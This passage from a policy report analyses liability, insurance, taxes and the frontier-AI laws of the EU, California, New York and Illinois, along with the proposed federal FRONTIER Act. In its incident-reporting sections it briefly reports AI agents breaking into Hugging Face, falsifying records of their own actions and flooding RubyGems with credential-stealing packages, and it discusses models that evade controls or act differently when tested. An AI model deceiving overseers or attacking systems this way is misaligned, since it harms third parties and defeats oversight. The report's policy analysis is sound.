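Trout expects little from a broad mandate with policies of around $100 million, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries. The alternative is a narrow mandate requiring each of the few companies at the frontier to have at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from an outside insurer with a strong credit rating. Insurers probably wouldn't offer that much voluntarily, so the government would encourage developers to form a jointly owned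 insurer, and threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover together if the developers didn't. Harvard College (2026), announcing a talk by Weil, describes a related proposal in which the required cover grows with a model's dangerous capabilities.

A $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year at a premium of 10% of the cover. Large developers can afford that, and an insurer with $2 billion at stake has good reason to inspect containment. Pricing would still be crude. Insurers have been fairly good at managing risks they knew about, including nuclear accidents, but they were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long pandemic lockdowns. A crude premium based on a developer's size can discourage dangerous activity, but only a premium or a condition tied to particular precautions rewards a developer for taking them. Trout's employer sells AI insurance and could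 benefit from a mandate, though it did not fund the paper.

### A tax on danger or speed

A tax can encourage safety even in companies that could never pay for an accident. Shavell gives the example of a firm with $100,000 in assets whose pollution has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The firm could pay only a tenth of the damage afterwards, but it can afford a tax of $10,000, which equals the expected harm. If the tax falls as the danger falls, the firm has the right incentive to reduce the danger. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. To set it, the government has to estimate the harm in advance, whereas a court can measure the harm after it happens.

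A government that could not estimate the danger of each model might tax speed instead. In Gan's model, described earlier, a racing developer loses 2.75% of its expected earnings by arriving a month later. A charge of about 2.7% for each month sooner it arrives would make it accept any delay that the industry as a whole would accept. But a tax office cannot observe how fast a developer would have gone without the tax, so it would have to tax something visible, such as the computing power used for capability research. The same chips also do safety research and serve customers, so a developer would save money by relabelling its capability research as one of those.

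Kapelko proposes a voluntary version in which a regulator arranges deals between developers to share computing power, data or designs. These deals speed up development, so the regulator charges a fee equal to the expected harm from the acceleration and spends the money on alignment research. Developers take part because finding a partner and checking its compliance themselves would cost more than the fee.

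In Kapelko's model, the chance that an AI is safe is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research before launch and λ is how fast that research progresses. With λ = 0.1 and five years of research, the chance is 39%. A deal that brings the launch forward by a tenth of a year lowers it by about 0.6 percentage points. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, the fee, which equals the increase in expected damage, is about $600 million. Two companies that expect to gain $1 billion from the deal would pay it.

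If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the fee rises to $6 billion and the companies either drop the deal or arrange it privately. Dropping it avoids the acceleration but raises no money for safety. So the voluntary fee raises the least money when the danger is greatest. It also applies only when companies cooperate, so a developer that races alone pays nothing. Kapelko shows that the scheme fails if too much of the funded research also makes models more capable, because each deal would then speed up the race both directly and through the research it funds.

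### Paying for good practice

Governments can also reward safety. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues that rewards are more realistic than mandates while American politicians oppose restrictions, and that they would help discover what future mandates should require. Arbel suggests four kinds:

- tax credits for safety research;
- tax credits for customers who buy certified models, at perhaps 10% of the price;
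- preference in government purchasing;
- public awards.

The research credit is modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidised research on rare diseases. Drug companies had money but little reason to spend it on so few patients. Hundreds of new treatments followed the subsidy. Arbel sees the same weak incentive in AI, saying that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team but gave it 1% to 2%.

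A government can count the patients with a rare disease, but it would have much more trouble telling safety research from research that makes a model more useful. A developer could claim the credit for work it had planned anyway, and taxpayers would get nothing new. Arbel thinks developers would be irrational to game a modest subsidy, because they already have every reason to invest in capabilities, but this underestimates how easy gaming would be. Independent audits of what the money paid for would reduce the problem.

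The subsidy may also have to be large. In the invented example above, a $50 million measure saved the developer $10 million, so the government would have to pay 80% of the cost. And if safety research becomes cheaper or more productive, developers may respond by moving faster, as they do in Gan's model.

Unlike most national measures, credits for customers would also influence foreign developers, who would want their models to qualify. The credits work only if dangerous models cannot pass the qualifying test. Awards cost even less, but the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. Workplaces in a voluntary American safety programme have injury rates about half their industry average, according to Arbel, but safe workplaces may be more likely to join.

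### Which measures these instruments can bring about

Strict liability would improve containment against ordinary break-ins more than it would improve other safety measures. Under it, Hugging Face could have claimed its clean-up costs without proving that OpenAI was careless, and a developer that expected such claims would have a reason to fix its test environments. An insurer could add inspections. Liability and insurance together could also improve misuse monitoring where victims can identify the model involved.

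Insurance is also better suited than lawsuits to protecting model weights. An insurer can inspect a developer's locks and access controls before a theft, while a victim may never learn that the attacker used a stolen model, and so may never sue. Subsidies are the natural way to fund safety research that developers share with their rivals.

None of these instruments is a good way to bring about a long pause. LawAI notes that courts could not reasonably hold a developer responsible for the harm that results when its progress pushes the leading developers to move faster and take less care. A tax on speed could work in principle, but governments do not yet have the measurements it would require.

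Liability gives developers another reason not to disclose accidents, and victims can't sue intruders they haven't identified. Liability would therefore work better alongside legal duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

Liability, insurance and taxes work least well for the largest harms. If an AI system caused $1 trillion in damage, a court could not collect that sum from a company that didn't have it, and a $2 billion insurance policy would cover only 0.2% of the loss. A tax would depend on the probability of such harm, which experts dispute. For the strictest safeguards against biological misuse and loss of control, governments therefore have to set minimum requirements before an accident happens.

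## What existing laws require of developers

Four laws contain the most detailed duties for frontier developers in Europe and the United States. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 follows in stages in 2027 and 2028. Most of their requirements involve disclosure, and none of the laws limits how quickly a developer may build AI.

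The three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of their duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The AI Act has a lower compute threshold and no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", the potential for serious harm on a wide scale.

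The state laws cover "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition includes only harm that results from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

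| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| Models covered | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Safety framework | Code: submit one to the EU's AI Office | Publish one and follow it | Same | Same |
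| Risk assessment | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Publish summaries of the company's own assessments | Same | Same |
| Risks from internal use | Unclear | Send the state summaries, normally every three months | Same | Same |
| Incident reporting | "Without undue delay"; Code: 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| Security of weights | Protect the model adequately | Describe practices in the framework and follow them | Same | Same |
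| External audit | Code: outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Under the EU's general directive | Yes, for safety staff | No section on it | Yes, for safety staff |
| Power to restrict a model | Commission can order restriction, withdrawal or recall | No | Registration only | Registration only |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

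### Company promises with legal force

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased weights and risks from internal use. The Legislature found in the act that the major developers had already "voluntarily established" such frameworks, but that not all of them were reporting enough. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final version of the RAISE Act, repeats this finding almost word for word. It requires slightly more than the California act, because developers must describe "in detail" how each one "handles" a topic rather than how it "approaches" it. This should make a vague framework harder to defend.

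The state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, which changes little for the five leading American developers because they all had one already. Mistral and Z.ai had none, but the laws would require one from either company only if its revenue passed $500 million. The requirement to disclose particular facts matters more. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. xAI specified no outside testing of Grok 4.1, but for a new model covered by the law it would have to disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

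A legal duty also makes it harder for companies to abandon a practice. A large developer can no longer withdraw its framework, and must follow it until it changes it. But it can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the act did not prevent this. The law sets no minimum standard for what a framework must contain, and Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks commit developers to little.

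SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. The ban extends beyond the framework. For example, if a large developer falsely claimed to have hired an auditor under the White House accord, California's attorney general could argue that it had broken the law.

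### Europe's optional code

The AI Act requires developers to describe and reduce systemic risks. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and must protect the models and the hardware they run on. Because these duties are worded generally, the EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 with more detail on how to meet them. Companies can show that they comply with the act by signing the code or by other means.

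Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Meta must still comply with the act, but it has to find another way to persuade the European Commission that it does. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the Commission intends to focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and says they can count on "increased trust".

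Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, impose fines, and order a developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the European market. In an early test of the system, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. LawAI's account describes that report but no order or fine.

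### Incidents that nobody has to report

All three state laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and they define it in the same four ways:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
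- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth definition could apply. Some of the agents had falsified the records of their own actions, which looks like deception. But the developer must also decide whether the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and LawAI doubts that any developer could judge this confidently. LawAI concludes that the California definition will often not cover agents that escape and attack other computers, or even the theft of model weights by a foreign state.

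The amount of computation used to train the model could create another gap. Public information does not confirm whether the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the attack took more than 10^26 operations to train. If it took fewer, California law encourages OpenAI to report what the model did but does not require it.

Europe's definition has a different defect, because it could leave a break-in that damages only data outside the duty. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The AI Act takes this definition from rules for finished AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, where "property" seems to mean physical objects.

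The Commission's guidelines and the code both add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. Neither is binding, but LawAI finds this reading convincing because the duty exists to tell regulators about dangers they cannot see for themselves. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in but not an incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A likely explanation for the difference is that the duty is vague enough to let a company choose what to report, and that the Hugging Face break-in was already public. The start of enforcement doesn't explain it, because both incidents happened before the Commission could impose fines. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Medicare breach.

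A compulsory report may not reach the people who need it. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. If California's 15-day limit had applied, the company would have had to report the breach by 27 August, two weeks before it told Australia. But the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, and none of the state laws requires developers to tell the victim. That office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the act gives it no authority to warn other developers exposed to the same fault.

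The reports can also be very short. California only requires developers to describe the incident briefly and state when it happened, why it counts as critical and whether they were using the model internally. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, and SB 53 does not let the office order a technical investigation.

Executive order N-9-26 requires California officials to recommend changes to the state's law, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers cases like the Hugging Face break-in. LawAI proposes that developers report certain events even if they cause no harm, including a model evading its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack and the theft of unreleased weights. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, whatever their size. Developers would also have to make reasonable efforts to detect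 incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting by not looking. The proposal would also let the state compel records and testimony.

Defining incidents by observable events would remove most of the guesswork, but the main drawback is the number of reports it would produce. LawAI itself cites an Axios report that developers and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour by frontier models. A small state office could not read that many reports, so a wider definition would need a way to separate serious escapes from trivial ones.

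### Protection for staff and for weights

California and Illinois protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is violating the act or posing a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and update the employee monthly on their response to the concern.

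Under California's law, once one of these employees shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This makes quietly dismissing an employee riskier for the company than under ordinary rules.

But an engineer who works on training and discovers a danger by chance may not be a covered employee. General employment law would still protect the engineer for reporting a violation of the law, but a danger may not be illegal. These sections also don't cover disclosures to journalists, so they would not have protected the employees who told the press about their fears over unreleased models. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

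The state laws require a developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights and then do what it described, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little. European law requires adequate protection, so the Commission can decide that a company's chosen level is too low. None of the four laws specifies which attackers a developer must be able to stop. Whether a developer takes the expensive step from resisting criminals to resisting foreign intelligence services therefore depends largely on company policy, or on what the Commission considers adequate.

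### The audit that Illinois added

Illinois requires the most intrusive of the disclosure measures, an annual independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) dates the signing to 6 July 2026 and describes the audit as a significant step beyond what the other two states require. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) emphasises how closely the rest of the act follows its predecessors, which suggests that a common state model is emerging.

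The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have proven competence and access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a partner such as Accenture, which is investing in evaluation alongside Anthropic, could audit Anthropic.

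The audit has three limits:

- It checks whether a company has followed its framework and the act's disclosure rules, not whether the framework is strict enough.
- It covers only one section of the act. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them.
- The company may redact the report before publishing it, and the act guarantees state officials only a redacted copy.

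Still, an auditor who can see the full documents can discover that a company skipped a test it claimed to have run, which outsiders usually can't. The auditor's report must also assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority, which is one of the weakest points in the companies' own frameworks.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a draft of SB 53 that required audits from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law does not require them. Illinois's audit requirement starts two years earlier than the draft's would have. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers often lack audit experience or the independence the act requires.

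Two other California bills dealt with who would do this checking. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. In those versions, certification was voluntary and neither bill required developers to hire an auditor, so the bills would have supported an audit requirement like Illinois' but not replaced it.

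### Release, internal use and speed

State legislators have tried to restrict model releases, but those provisions have not survived. New York's original RAISE bill would have barred developers from releasing models that they themselves judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations" without "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amended act, which she signed on 27 March 2026, follows California's law much more closely and does not include the release ban.

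California had gone through something similar in 2024, when its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill's successor "very light-touch". Most of the measures that survived in both states cost developers little. These are largely the measures companies will take voluntarily, so the state laws add least where a measure's benefit to the public most exceeds its benefit to the developer.

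New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement does not amount to licensing. In Illinois the penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees. Only the European Commission can order a model off the market because it is dangerous, and its power to do so is limited to Europe.

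Controls on models used only inside the company are almost as rare. The state laws require large developers to submit regular summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. They don't specify what an assessment must cover, so a company can limit what officials learn by examining less. LawAI suggests that developers report details including what systems an internal model can reach, how much computing power goes to AI-directed research, and whether the model behaves differently when it detects it is being tested. It advises technical staff to press their employers to write such commitments into company frameworks, where the commitments become binding until the company changes them.

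The EU's AI Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally, because it mainly covers models placed on the EU market. OpenAI said that the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part, and LawAI argues that its involvement brought the whole incident within the act. The act might not have covered an attack by internal models alone. In Congress, a draft revision of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

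None of the four laws limits how fast developers can build models or sets a minimum wait between them. A developer could create a binding limit for itself by writing a pause into its framework, since California could then fine it for not pausing. The threat of a fine would make a cautious company's promise more credible, but it would also give every company a reason to leave such a promise out.

### Small fines and early evidence

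A $1 million fine is small relative to a frontier developer's revenue. At its revenue rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every 16 minutes and $3 million, the maximum fine for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois, in less than an hour. A European fine of 3% of turnover would be almost $1 billion at that rate. The company in the earlier invented example saved $40 million by skipping a measure. A single state fine would not change that decision, but a European one could.

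If a state finds that a developer lied about safety, the developer could lose customers as well as pay a fine, and the finding could help people who sue it. Penalties can also add up because the laws set them per violation. These pressures work best on companies that care about their reputation, which are also the most likely to comply anyway.

Evidence that the laws have changed behaviour is modest so far. It includes the fuller frameworks and Anthropic's incident-reporting procedures described earlier. OpenAI's report to the AI Office is the clearest case of a developer telling a regulator about a specific failure under one of these laws, though the example is weaker because the report doesn't mention RubyGems. Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply with the California and New York laws to need only modest adjustments for Illinois until the audits begin.

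California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of reported incidents from 1 January 2027, followed by New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. A low number in the first summary would be hard to interpret, because the definition of a reportable incident leaves out most of the incidents that became public in 2026.

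## The dispute over a federal mandate in the United States

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. The most detailed proposal with support from both parties is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would turn much of what the state laws require into a national duty. It would also have outsiders judge whether the largest companies' safeguards are good enough and let the government stop a dangerous model in an emergency.

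### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. The duties grow with a company's revenue and spending over the previous three years.

| Tier | Money threshold over three years | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
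| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework and follow it; hire an auditor every year; register; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

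A company would enter a higher tier only if it passed both money thresholds. A company that had spent $10 billion on training but sold nothing would need neither a framework nor an auditor, however capable its model was. Officials could raise the thresholds, including the one for computing power, but could not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

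The annual audit closely follows the one in Illinois and checks whether a company has kept to its own framework. The verifier's job is harder, because it must judge whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate, including for models that the company uses only internally. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier sends its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot soften it first. The company then has 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommended repairs, but the bill contains no explicit penalty for failing to make them.

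The bill would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Its definition is wider than those in the state laws because it includes the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify if one of the models involved was above the threshold, though the bill doesn't define "loss of control". As under the state laws, the developer would have to tell officials but not the victim.

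A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, license the verifiers and receive the reports. The US attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation per day. In the earlier example, a company saved $40 million by skipping a measure, and a fine of $1 million a day would cancel that saving in 40 days. State attorneys general who had opted in to receive the reports could also sue. This matters because the Under Secretary would work for a president who prefers self-policing. However, a state's case would have to pause if the federal government sued over the same violations.

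The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and be renewable only on new findings. Violations could bring penalties of $10 million a day and, if wilful, up to ten years in prison. These rules would also protect developers, because no federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the same grounds by any other route. The Commerce Department could not repeat its June suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 on grounds of imminent catastrophe without following this procedure and giving the developer a chance to contest the evidence.

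### From a freeze on state laws to a floor

The most disputed part of the bill is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Earlier attempts at preemption offered little in exchange. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

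On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which combined preemption of state laws with federal safety duties. For three years, or longer if Congress renewed the freeze, it would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The freeze extended well beyond catastrophic risk, and Trahan's office said it would also displace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, opposed the freeze, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. So did 203 state lawmakers from 42 states.

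The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills and narrowed the preemption. The July bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave in place state laws on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and the state's own use of AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets. The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft. Whistleblower protection is not among the three areas, so the state protections would probably survive. The July bill contains no such protections, although Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists them in the June draft.

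Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that the bill would preempt state laws at once, while the market for federal verifiers would take years to develop. The bill's text supports him. Large developers would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor, and verifiers would start work up to a year after the government licensed the first of them. The bill also no longer limited preemption to three years, so it would be permanent. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits of all frontier developers, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Like Carson, it wanted the state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready.

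On 19 November Trahan answered most of this criticism in a published outline that replaces the July clause with "floor" preemption, under which a state law survives if it protects people more than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, and the wording will matter because a law can be stricter than another in one respect and weaker in a different one. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, while the July bill gives them 72 hours. If a future California law kept the 15 days but covered many more incidents, a court would have to decide which law was more protective.

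The July bill is already stricter than the state laws on incidents and fines, so a floor would at first preserve little beyond the duties that the states impose sooner. It would matter more later, because states could pass stricter laws.

### After the November elections

The Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. That makes a federal law more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Her bill would then be stricter, but it would lose the Republican whose support gives it the best chance of becoming law.

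H.R. 9925 has little time left to pass. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on the core of a law or on whether it should preempt state laws.

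Public support for regulating AI has outpaced action in Congress. In a September poll reported by the Associated Press, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans. Neither result shows which duties people want the law to impose on developers.

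The administration has meanwhile opposed state laws even in Republican states. Utah's HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, used the same 10^26 threshold and put its heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. It would have required them to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that children might use would also have had to publish a plan to protect children. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, so the dispute evidently did not turn most of his party's voters against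 him.

### How far a mandate could go

HB 286 called for little beyond disclosure, the mildest form of mandate. A stricter law can require an outside audit of what a company discloses, or tests chosen by someone other than the developer. Under any of these requirements, the company still decides when to release its model. A law that lets an agency block a release takes away part of that decision, though the release goes ahead unless the agency objects. Under licensing, the company must wait for the agency's approval, so a slow or understaffed agency delays every model.

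Pielemeier and colleagues compared the main policy statements of five companies. The table arranges the companies by the strictest duty each supports, alongside the administration and the July bill.

| Who | Strictest duty supported | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Licensing | A regulator would license advanced models and the data centres that train them; the plan dates from 2023 |
| Anthropic | Power to block release | A new agency would test models and could block one that posed a significant risk of catastrophe |
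| OpenAI | Audit, perhaps testing | Every state law should require a framework, audits and incident reports; a federal centre would test models, but OpenAI doesn't address whether it could stop a release |
| Google | Audit | Auditors would first check whether a company followed its own process, and the company would certify its own new models |
| Meta | None of these | Offers the government partly trained models and technical staff, but rejects review before release |
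| Trump administration | None of these | Voluntary testing |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Audit, with an emergency power to block | No routine government tests and no licences for models |

Policy statements are easy for a company to make, and Microsoft's is three years old, but they show where a deal is possible. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both the large developers and safety advocates. Disclosure is easy to agree on because the leading companies already publish frameworks, but companies have been slower to accept outside review, so agreement on audits is more significant.

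The administration asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", before its June executive order ruled out compulsory licences. The Associated Press's list of the proposed standard's subjects covers child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education, but not catastrophic risk.

Smaller developers have different worries. Cohere, a Canadian company that competes with the five, has pushed back against their calls for regulation. Developers of open-weight models have the most to lose from a power to block models. An agency can order a company to switch off a model running on its own servers, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. A cautious agency would therefore have to decide before the release and would have reason to be stricter. The July bill doesn't grant that power, though it treats releasing the weights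 of an existing model as a change that requires a new public report. It also leaves unclear whether a startup that adapts someone else's open-weight frontier model would count as a frontier developer.

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would go further than licensing. Their bills would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had staff and safety rules, and would ban superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* puts the House bill's threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's.

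### The case for waiting

Someone can accept that companies spend too little on protecting third parties and still think Congress should wait, because a bad mandate could be worse than none and would be hard to repeal.

The science of assessing AI risk is immature. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, yet experts disagree widely about how large that risk is. Two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer could hire the more lenient one. The bill lets verifiers propose their own methods and requires the government to revoke a licence when those methods become obsolete, but neither provision supplies a method that works. This is a good reason not to require models to pass a benefit-risk test yet, but it doesn't justify delaying incident reporting or compliance audits. An engineer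 can report a break-in, and an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

Early rules can also lock in weak practices. Officials who need a standard quickly tend to write down what companies already do, and a company that meets the standard can then claim it has done enough. A federal standard based on the median company framework in SaferAI's comparison would give legal approval to practices that some companies have already improved on. The July bill partly guards against this by requiring the Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements every year. But that official could leave the requirements weak, and permanent preemption would have prevented the states from setting stricter ones. A federal floor, which states can exceed, removes most of this danger.

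Compliance costs are a more familiar complaint. At a hypothetical $5 million per annual audit, three years of audits would take 30% of a company's revenue over that period if it had just entered the large tier, but 0.3% if it had just entered the tier above. A mandate could therefore protect the biggest companies from competition. But the smaller company would also have spent at least $1 billion on developing AI, and the audits would add at most 1.5% to that. A startup that trains smaller models would owe nothing. The cost of lawsuits and staff time under a new law is harder to estimate, and a shortage of qualified auditors could hurt newcomers more if the large developers book them first.

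CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Roughly $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is almost no help in estimating the cost of auditing a handful of frontier developers.

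Opponents also argue that delay would help China. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned in June against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Her original sponsorship of the FRONTIER Act is consistent with that warning, because the bill lets a company publish its report on the day it releases a model and doesn't require anyone to approve the release. Outside an emergency, the duties would take staff time and require some disclosure, but they would delay a release by very few weeks. The China argument is much stronger against licensing or a compulsory wait, which would slow every American developer but no Chinese ones.

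Finally, large companies may write rules that suit themselves. The companies pushing hardest for audits and frameworks often already have them, so a mandate would cost their rivals more. This concern has some merit, but the five companies disagree too much for any one law to suit them all, and Anthropic is asking for an agency that could block the company's own models. Under the July bill, capture is most likely to occur because developers choose their own verifiers. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, but a verifier that wants to keep a client still has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic has proposed assigning assessors at random, which would remove that incentive. Delaying a mandate doesn't avoid capture either, because companies write voluntary standards with even less supervision.

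These objections are strong against licensing, moderate against audits, and weak against incident reporting. They support a mandate that starts with requirements that inspectors can already check.

### Rules that followed practice in aviation

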